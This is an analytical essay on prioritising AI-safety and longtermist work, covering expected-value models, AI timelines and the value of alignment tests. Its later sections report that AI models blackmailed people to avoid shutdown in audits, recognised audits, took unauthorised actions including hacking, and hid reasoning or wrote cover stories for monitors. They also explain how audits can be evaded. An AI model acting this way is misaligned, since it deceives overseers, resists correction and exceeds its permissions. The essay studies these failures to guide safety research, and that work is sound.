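A low or uncertain *F* could also mean that nothing anyone does will change it much. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) compares two campaigns for a city bill, each with an even chance of success. In one, the councillors are undecided. In the other, they will follow the mayor, who has already decided, but the campaigners don't know which side she chose. Lobbying the councillors is much more useful in the first case.

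The same reasoning applies to any outcome whose underlying chance *p* is unknown. If effort moves the log-odds by a fixed amount, its expected effect is proportional to

*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) − Var(*p*)

where *p̄* is the planner's average estimate of *p* and Var(*p*) is the variance of her estimates. A planner who thinks *p* is equally likely to be 1% or 99% should therefore expect about 25 times less from the same effort than one who is sure that *p* is 50%.

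Moorhouse, who wrote the text, thinks the chance of a great future is most likely close to zero, but he gives about a 10% probability to its being somewhere in the middle and a small probability to its being nearly certain. This makes the expected effect of work on flourishing about 60% smaller than if he were sure that the chance equalled his average estimate. The expected effect of work on survival shrinks less, because people know more about survival. For instance, near misses with nuclear weapons are evidence that survival wasn't always guaranteed. Survival work therefore looks about twice as good relative to flourishing work as it did before, which would reduce flourishing work's eightfold advantage in the earlier example to about fourfold. Moorhouse calls the correction real but modest, though it could be much larger for someone surer that the outcome is fixed. He is also cautious about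 drawing conclusions from such abstract categories.

His most practical advice is to be optimistic about the factor one isn't working on. Suppose one safety project would cut the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points in worlds where *F* is 5%, and another would cut it by one percentage point in equally likely worlds where *F* is 40%. The first adds 0.001 (0.02 × 0.05) to expected value in its worlds and the second adds 0.004 (0.01 × 0.40), so the second is better although it prevents fewer catastrophes. A researcher can therefore target scenarios where alignment is harder than she expects while favouring those where politics goes well, because solving alignment is worth more in those scenarios.

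### Survival first

The simplest reason to deal with survival first is that an extinct civilisation can't correct its mistakes. If civilisation survives, other problems can be left to later generations, who will probably know more and might fix them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a similar rule of thumb, "Maxipok", under which people acting for the general good should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe.

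Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives an example in which following Maxipok does harm. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but its permanent authoritarian controls would lower the value of the future by 5%. Compared with a future that has neither extinction nor the controls, the expected value is 99% without the government and 95% with it. Following Maxipok would still mean choosing the government. The rule would be safe if nearly all futures were either close to worthless or close to the best possible, because then only the chance of getting a good one would matter. Forethought doubts that futures are split this way, partly because different groups may divide the universe's resources, and some may use their share well while others use it badly.

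Some readers of *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the same argument, thought it attacked too strict a version of the rule. One replied that a rule of thumb only has to give good answers more often than the alternatives do. The same reader suspected that most permanent mistakes would destroy over 90% of the future's value, which would make them existential catastrophes that people following Maxipok would already try to prevent. Another noted that the United States, China and Russia could agree not to end the world much more easily than they could agree on which values to make permanent. This last reply is the strongest for choosing a policy, because a goal that rivals share is easier to reach.

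If advanced AI lets governments enforce a constitution or a division of space indefinitely, some choices this century could last as long as extinction would, and later generations couldn't repair the damage from bad ones. Those choices are the parts of *F* that people can't safely postpone. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) acknowledges the common objection that the effects of working on value will fade over thousands of years, while extinction lasts. That objection is weaker for choices that could be enforced indefinitely than for ordinary institutions that a later parliament could change, so work on those institutions competes less well with survival work.

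Keeping choices open is also less useful in the worlds that need it most. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* points out that people living in a dystopia are unlikely to be able or motivated to reflect carefully and change course. Suppose a surviving future has a 70% chance of being worth +1 and a 30% chance of being worth −1, for an average of 0.4. If people could always turn a bad future into a neutral one, the average would rise to 0.7. If they could do so a tenth of the time, it would rise to only 0.43. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that the option value argument for survival is weak, since indifferent or malicious rulers probably account for most of the expected harm, but still conclude that preventing extinction is worthwhile.

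### The worst outcomes

If the future might be worse than nothing, raising *S* isn't always good. Mogensen notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that the case for preventing extinction depends largely on whether the future is desirable, and that some people see our treatment of animals as a bad sign for how we would treat digital minds that we regard as tools. Such worries don't justify trying to cause extinction. People who take them seriously have argued that it would betray everyone with different values and might cause other catastrophes.

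Some people conclude instead that effort should go to preventing s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. The earlier example assumed 90% survival and a surviving future worth 20%. If there is also a small chance that the surviving future is as bad as the best one is good, then shifting one percentage point of probability, given survival, from that outcome to the ordinary one adds 0.9 × 0.01 × 1.2 = 0.0108. This is more than five times what a percentage point of survival adds. If the suffering counts ten times as heavily, the same shift adds about 0.09, or 46 times as much as a point of survival.

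These figures strongly favor work on s-risks, but the chance of such a future may be far below 1%, and there may be no known way to reduce it. MacAskill would weight bad things roughly four to ten times as heavily as good ones. He still tentatively ranks s-risk work below work on great futures, because he expects such suffering to be less common than missed opportunities and finds it hard to see what would prevent it. Someone who gave suffering much more weight could accept his other estimates and reach the opposite conclusion.

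Center on Long-Term Risk's *Strategic implications of AI scenarios* describes how the goal of preventing the worst suffering changes which research to choose. Companies have commercial reasons to make AI obey its users, and governments may fund that work too once failures become expensive. Fewer people will study how to prevent the worst suffering, so an extra researcher may add more there even if the general alignment problem attracts plenty of money. The difference is largest if AI develops slowly, because companies and governments then have time to act. If AI arrives suddenly, ordinary safety work is neglected as well.

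### How much time is left

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) applies the same product to the date when AI fully automates AI research. Forethought calls it a rough research note and is less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. MacAskill and Mia Taylor distinguish two kinds of impact. Takeover impact is the reduction in the risk of AI takeover multiplied by the value of a future without takeover. Trajectory impact is the improvement in that value multiplied by the chance of avoiding takeover.

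| | Automated by end of 2027 | By end of 2035 | By end of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely leader | A current American front-runner | Probably the US, possibly China | US or China, about equally |
| State of the world | Much like early 2026 | AI has had a decade to spread | AI deeply integrated into society |
| Progress afterwards | Very fast, driven by software | Probably slower | Probably slower still |
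| Value without takeover, Taylor | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Value without takeover, MacAskill | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

By these estimates, a future without takeover is worth about 30–50% more on medium timelines than on short ones, and 55–90% more on medium timelines than on long ones. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

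In the appendix, MacAskill and Taylor explain how they got these numbers. They assume that nearly all value lies in near-best futures, and that reaching one requires meeting four conditions. The world must avoid ending up with fewer than 20 people controlling almost everything, and it must avoid any other global catastrophe. Enough people with power must have good values, and they must then avoid serious failures of reflection or bargaining. MacAskill and Taylor each guessed the chance of meeting each condition and multiplied the four chances together.

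The guesses are fragile. Forethought says that the main drawback of short timelines is the greater risk of extreme concentration of power, but most of the gap between 2027 and 2035 comes from the last two hurdles. If both scenarios had the same chances of clearing those two, the advantage of 2035 would fall to 4% on Taylor's figures and 6% on MacAskill's. Taylor calls her numbers for the values and reflection hurdles "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is particularly unsure about reflection. Taylor also seems to have made an arithmetic error, since her four chances for 2045 multiply to 0.157, not 0.14, which would make 2035 about 75% better than 2045 instead of 93%. The low scores for 2045 depend heavily on the belief that China is more likely to lead by then and that its dominance would be worse. MacAskill and Taylor admit that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another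 day, could have put short timelines first.

Their advice depends on what a person has to offer. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should probably aim at short timelines, where there is no time to train anyone else and their work is hard to replace. Funders should aim closer to 2035. They would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well by 2027, but with more time they could build organisations and perhaps hire AI researchers in large numbers. Their resources can also grow while they wait. The effective altruism community, to which many of these funders belong, has grown by 10–25% a year, which over eight years would multiply its resources by between two and six. This distinction between researchers and funders is more dependable than the estimates of value, because it would still make sense if all three futures were equally good.

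Forethought tentatively recommends that people trying to improve the future, rather than prevent AI takeover, focus on long timelines, mainly because takeover is less likely in them. That reason is weak by itself. If the chance of avoiding takeover rose from 80% to 90%, work to improve the future would have only an eighth more impact, and a small loss of influence over AI companies could cancel that gain. Forethought expects safety researchers to have less influence by 2045.

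### Short, long or broad timelines

Weighting by probability can reverse these recommendations. Suppose a researcher could cut takeover risk by two percentage points if timelines are short and by one if they are medium, and a medium-timeline future is worth 40% more than a short-timeline one. Short timelines have more leverage, by 2 to 1.4. But if she thinks medium timelines are twice as likely, working on them does more expected good.

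Oscar Delaney's *What timelines to act on* gives reasons to focus on short AI timelines and reasons to focus on long ones. If timelines are short, fewer people will have had time to contribute, and researchers can predict the relevant technology and politics better. Switching from short-term plans to long-term ones is also easier than the reverse. If the overall risk is low, most of it may lie in worlds where AI arrives unusually early. Long timelines, however, give junior people time to gain influence, and leave time for a treaty or a social movement, which may need many steps in sequence. A later American government might also be more receptive to regulation. Someone who expects disaster might also plan for long timelines because those are the scenarios where there is enough time to prevent it.

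Delaney finds the reasons for short timelines slightly stronger and suggests aiming at about the 30th percentile, the date by which the planner thinks AI has a 30% chance of arriving. He calls this very simplistic and says that in theory people should weigh their impact across all timelines. He also wants people to specialise, with staff at leading AI companies concentrating on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones, even if they agree on every probability.

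The philosopher Toby Ord, whose view of timelines Delaney shares, thinks people should plan for a broad range of them instead of choosing between short and long ones. His median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% range runs from three to a hundred years away. He gives the example of a book that needs five years to have an effect, which would keep 80% of its value because he sees a one-in-five chance that AI arrives first. Founding a research field or training students also takes years, but the effects can grow enormously. Ord thinks the world at large does too little to prepare for early AI, while people already working on AI safety may do too little to prepare for its arriving late.

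One reader agreed that timelines should be broad but still thought most people should focus on short ones. The reader put the chance of fully automated AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. That estimate puts Delaney's 30th percentile about three years away, while Ord's probably puts it in the early or middle 2030s, though the two forecasts are for slightly different milestones. The reader also argued that short timelines are riskier and more neglected, and that work aimed at them usually remains useful if AI takes longer. That last point is persuasive for monitoring tools and emergency plans, but these don't replace a treaty or a new generation of researchers, which nobody can produce quickly.

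The reader's main doubt was about the value of the future. The case for concentrating on short timelines is much weaker if a large share of effort should go to improving futures that avoid disaster and if that work has more leverage on long timelines. The reader rejected both premises but was very uncertain about them. People who seem to disagree about timelines may therefore disagree about *F* instead.

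Another reader wanted more work on lengthening timelines, because short ones leave too little time to solve alignment. The estimates for 2027 and 2035 seem to support this, but they can't show how much a deliberate delay would achieve. Forethought expects slower and safer progress in 2035 partly because a late arrival would suggest AI is hard to improve. A treaty that postponed an easy breakthrough would give people more years to prepare, but it wouldn't make the breakthrough slower once it came.

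## How can researchers tell which scenario they are in?

Researchers learn more every year about how difficult alignment is, and they can shift effort between pessimistic and optimistic scenarios as they do. But gathering evidence is only worthwhile if some possible result would lead them to shift that effort.

### What a test is worth

In the earlier example of a field with two research programmes, A yields 60 units only if alignment is hard, and B yields 20 only if it is easy. If the two scenarios are equally likely, putting everyone on A has an expected yield of 30, compared with 10 for B. A field that could learn the truth first would choose A in the hard scenario and B in the easy one, which raises the expected yield to 40 and makes perfect knowledge worth 10 units.

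Real tests make mistakes, so suppose one gives the right answer 80% of the time. After a "hard" result, the field chooses A, with an expected yield of 48. After an "easy" result, there is still a 20% chance that alignment is hard, but the field chooses B because its expected yield is 16, compared with 12 for A. The two results are equally likely, so the test raises the overall expected yield from 30 to 32. At 75% accuracy it would add nothing, because an "easy" result would leave a 25% chance that alignment is hard, and the two programmes would then have the same expected yield.

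Suppose a more lenient test, which models always pass if alignment is easy and pass half the time if it is hard. A failure proves that alignment is hard, but the field was going to choose A anyway. A pass lowers the chance that alignment is hard from 50% to 33%, which is still above 25%. The field chooses A either way, so the test does not help it decide.

| What the field learns before choosing | Choice after good news | Choice after bad news | Expected yield |
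|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 30 |
| The truth | B | A | 40 |
| Result of a test that is right 80% of the time | B | A | 32 |
| Result of one lenient test | A | A | 30 |
| Results of two independent lenient tests | B if models pass both | A | 32.5 |

Two lenient tests are useful together because, if alignment were hard and the tests were independent, models would pass both only a quarter of the time. If a model that can fool one test can always fool the other, the second provides no further evidence.

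The lenient test is also useful to an optimist. Someone who puts the chance of the hard scenario at 10% would choose B without the test, for an expected yield of 18. The test raises her expected yield to 21 because she would switch to A after a failure. People can therefore disagree about whether a safety test is worth running even when they agree on how accurate it is.

Testing also takes effort. If the two scenarios are equally likely, the field should spend at most about 6% of its effort on the 80% test, and no more than a quarter even on finding out for certain which scenario it is in.

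### Misleading appearances

The lenient test illustrates Anthropic's warning that pessimistic scenarios may look optimistic until very powerful systems exist. In the extreme case, a pessimistic scenario passes every test that researchers can run today, so a pass doesn't help them tell which scenario they are in. Anthropic made finding out which scenario it was in one of its top priorities, but expected that the signs of a pessimistic one might be sudden and hard to spot.

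Chris Olah describes the difficulty of alignment as a probability distribution over levels, such as the difficulty of building the steam engine or of the Apollo programme. Researchers start with the easy levels and work up. Olah quotes a colleague's joke that they first tried the dumbest way to solve alignment, prompting, then the second dumbest, fine-tuning, and so on. Each method that works solves alignment at the levels where it is sufficient, and later methods build on it.

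Failure is often more informative than success. Suppose there are five levels of difficulty, each with a 20% chance, and researchers have a method that is enough for the easiest two. If it visibly fails, they can rule out those two, and the chance of each of the others rises to 33%. If it appears to work, they learn less, because a method that is too weak may also appear to work on today's models. If a method that is too weak appears to work half the time, apparent success raises the chance that the method is enough from 40% to only 57%. If it always appears to work, the chance stays at 40%.

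One response is to make the failures appear earlier. Olah suggested deliberately giving a model weaker supervision to see whether misalignment develops while the model is still too weak to be dangerous. Researchers could then measure how the problem changes as models become more capable or supervision improves. They might see a trend instead of being caught by surprise, if the weak model fails for the same reasons a strong one would.

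### How people read the evidence

Much of the hopeful evidence comes from automated audits. An AI auditor puts a model in a difficult situation, such as facing shutdown unless it harms people, and tries to make it misbehave. Another AI grades the transcript. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike reported that Anthropic's models did better in these audits with each major release between May and November 2025, and that OpenAI's and Google's models improved too. Simple remedies were very effective. Behaviour such as blackmailing people to avoid shutdown almost disappeared after Anthropic added some training material aimed at it.

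Models may behave better when they recognise that they are being audited. Anthropic found and removed training data that had made one model especially good at recognising audits, and the finished model was both less aware of being audited and less misaligned. Leike concluded that audit awareness explained only a small part of the improvement in alignment. His evidence counts against scenarios in which heavier reinforcement learning quickly makes models uncontrollable, and favours easier ones.

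Hubinger agreed that current models were mostly well aligned, but thought they hadn't yet met the hard problems. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he returned to three dangers whose chances of being catastrophic he had estimated in early 2024:

- He had given a 5–10% chance that learning to predict text would produce a misaligned model by itself. He lowered this to 1–5% because it hadn't happened as models grew.
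- He had given a 10–15% chance to reinforcement learning bringing out a misaligned character that the model had learned to imitate. Laboratories had met this problem, but only in models whose bad intentions were easy to detect.
- He had given a 20–25% chance to training on long tasks, such as running a business, producing a model that seeks power and hides its goals. Laboratories had done little of this training, so the good results so far were weak evidence about it.

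One reader of *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* replied that evidence on the hard parts already exists. Today's training methods have produced intelligent models that aren't ruthless optimisers, and the reader thought reinforcement learning selects too weakly for dangerous traits to change this. These models are good evidence against the idea that intelligence always brings ruthlessness, but they are weaker evidence about long tasks, because the amount of selection could grow a lot.

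Leike and Hubinger disagree mainly about the order of events. Leike wants to build an AI that is as good as people at alignment research and more trustworthy, then let it solve the harder problem of aligning superintelligence. He thinks this is feasible because people will still be able to read and understand its work. Hubinger supports the plan but warns that the hard problems may arrive while people still do much of the research, or that aligning the AI researcher may itself require solving some of them.

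The evidence from later in 2026 is more worrying. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the UK AI Security Institute had recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create fake online identities. OpenAI's agents had also hacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to Pachocki, those agents followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that violated the spirit of their training. Their training carried over only partly to a new situation, which makes it less likely that existing methods are enough.

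Pachocki also wrote that OpenAI's Astra model was significantly better aligned than its predecessor, but that reading its reasoning was becoming a less reliable way to monitor it. Models can now do more without writing down their reasoning, and are better at manipulating what they write. A laboratory's safety results can therefore improve while becoming weaker evidence. In the two-programme example, a fall in accuracy from 80% to 75% made a test worthless.

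Mills writes that by November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Sources said these models were hard or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted companies to stop training new models.

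OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. It also pointed out that it had delayed the training of a recent model to improve security.

If the employees are right, Anthropic's optimistic scenario has become much less likely, since the methods it relied on aren't controlling the newest models. Their accounts are less useful for distinguishing between the intermediate and pessimistic scenarios. In both, models would be hard to control until somebody found a better method, and the employees disagree about whether anybody will.

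Outsiders can't check these accounts, because the sources are anonymous and the models are secret. Worried employees may also be more willing than others to talk to a reporter. Critics mentioned in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) think the companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract favourable regulation. But saying that a product may never be safe to release is an odd way to advertise it, and some employees have given similar warnings under their own names. Hubinger said in September that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one. But a field can lack a plan even for a moderately hard problem, so his statement is better evidence that the company is unprepared than that alignment is very hard.

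### AI agents and the easier problems

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could do alignment research when success is easy to measure. They chose ten failures, including deception, flattery and revealing private information, and asked the agents to correct them in small open models. Working five at a time, the agents read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour and saw its scores on several benchmarks. They then tried again, continuing for up to two days.

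Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that AI agents reduced all ten alignment failures they worked on. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. On the seven failures that people had also worked on, the agents beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers. This comparison favours the agents because they could make about 150 attempts, while the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while the human methods averaged 20%. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

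These results make it more likely that measurable failures will be easy to fix, as in the steam-engine scenario. They have little bearing on failures people can't measure, where Hubinger expects most of the difficulty. Chen and colleagues note that new or rare failures may have no benchmark, and that others may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Experiments on those failures would be slow, so alignment might improve more slowly than capability.

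Automated research could make the evidence more misleading. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that it could convince people that a badly misaligned AI is safe, even if the AIs doing the research aren't trying to sabotage anything. A reader of Leike's article suggested that this could happen because copies of the same model may all make the same mistake, whereas human scientists make different mistakes and so can correct one another. People may also struggle to check the work. In *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, researchers who looked through hundreds of jargon-filled changes made by AI agents often formed a false impression of what had happened.

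The study by Chen and colleagues may still be a good reason to move people to programme A, even for someone whose view of the difficulty hasn't changed. Suppose agents can produce 15 of programme B's 20 units without help, and people can add only the other five. Then people should all join A whenever the chance of the hard scenario is above about 8%, instead of 25%. Some would still have to build the benchmarks that the agents need.

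### Deciding in advance when to change plans

People can explain away almost any single result, especially if accepting it would delay a product or end their project. They can make this harder by agreeing on signposts, meaning observations they will treat as reasons to change plans.

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 proposal, describes one way to tell. The bumpers are audits and monitoring systems that catch a misaligned model, like the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. If an audit finds a warning sign, the company looks for the cause, returns to an earlier stage of training and tries again until the warning signs stop. If its attempts repeatedly fail in the same way, it should change plans and try to explain why alignment doesn't seem tractable. A failure that persists after every fix suggests that the researchers don't understand its cause, whereas several unrelated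 failures may be separate mistakes.

The proposal doesn't specify how many failures are too many. Suppose that if alignment is easy, half of all training attempts produce an aligned model and the audits judge every model correctly. If alignment is hard, every attempt produces a misaligned model, and 5% of these models pass the audits. Starting from even odds, a pass at the first attempt raises the chance that alignment is easy to 91%. If the first four attempts fail and the fifth passes, that chance is only 43%. A company that ignored the four failures would be far too confident in the fifth model.

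*Putting up Bumpers* recognises this problem. Each repetition selects for models that can evade the audits. Two or three auditing methods might therefore become unreliable after a handful of attempts, while a larger set of excellent ones might last for thousands. The proposal is mainly for intermediate scenarios, and its assumptions become doubtful once models are much better than people at reasoning.

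The same proposal includes a way to measure how lenient the audits are. Researchers who know every audit would deliberately build a misaligned model and try to get it past them. If they succeeded half the time, passing the audits would be no better evidence than passing the lenient test in the two-programme example. If they succeeded one time in ten, a pass would be strong enough evidence to justify moving people to B. Even then, a real misaligned model might evade the audits in a way the researchers hadn't thought of.

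Companies already use thresholds when they release models. After OpenAI slowed the release of Astra in August 2026, it found that the model had reached the company's "critical" level for cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI planned to release the model broadly but initially limit its most powerful cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers. That threshold measures how dangerous a model's abilities are, not how hard the model is to align, so a plan for dividing research needs other indicators.

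A laboratory might decide, for example, that if models trained on long business tasks can hide their goals from a third of its audits, half of its post-training researchers will move to interpretability within three months. It should also decide who will judge the result, because the people whose projects would lose staff have a reason to dispute it. Pachocki wants outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies to enforce safety standards for further AI development, and these bodies could also judge some of the results. The laboratory should agree on what good news would move researchers the other way. Otherwise it will keep assigning more people to the hard scenario even if that scenario becomes less likely.

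### What slows a change of plan

Even clear evidence about which scenario researchers are in is of little use if they can't change direction in time. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment has far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them, so few specialists are free to move to a newly urgent area. Training newcomers could take years, since the 28 researchers in the study by Chen and colleagues had already worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Established researchers can move sooner, but often only by leaving their collaborators and a half-finished project.

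AI agents can switch research topics almost immediately, which could help a great deal. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith notes that human researchers are slow and scarce, and that superintelligence might leave them very little time for an enormous amount of difficult work. But Hubinger warns that people who haven't worked on the hard problems won't know exactly what they need an AI researcher to do, or be able to judge its work for it. Some people therefore have to start on those problems before the agents are ready to take over.

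Extra workers can't speed up every project. If each experiment takes five days and depends on the result of the last, 20 experiments take 100 days however many people or agents are available.

Delay also affects which work a field should start with. Suppose the two-programme field will learn the truth later, but anyone who switches programmes then will achieve only half as much. The expected yield is 35 if everyone starts on A and switches to B after good news, compared with 25 if everyone starts on B and switches to A after bad news. The field should start with the work that would lose most from waiting, which here is A, the work for the hard scenario.

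This seems to conflict with Olah's approach of starting with the easier scenarios and working towards the harder ones. That made more sense in 2023, when researchers were still developing the simple methods and AI agents couldn't do the work for them. Even then, he expected Anthropic to start more projects for pessimistic scenarios as it made progress on the optimistic ones.
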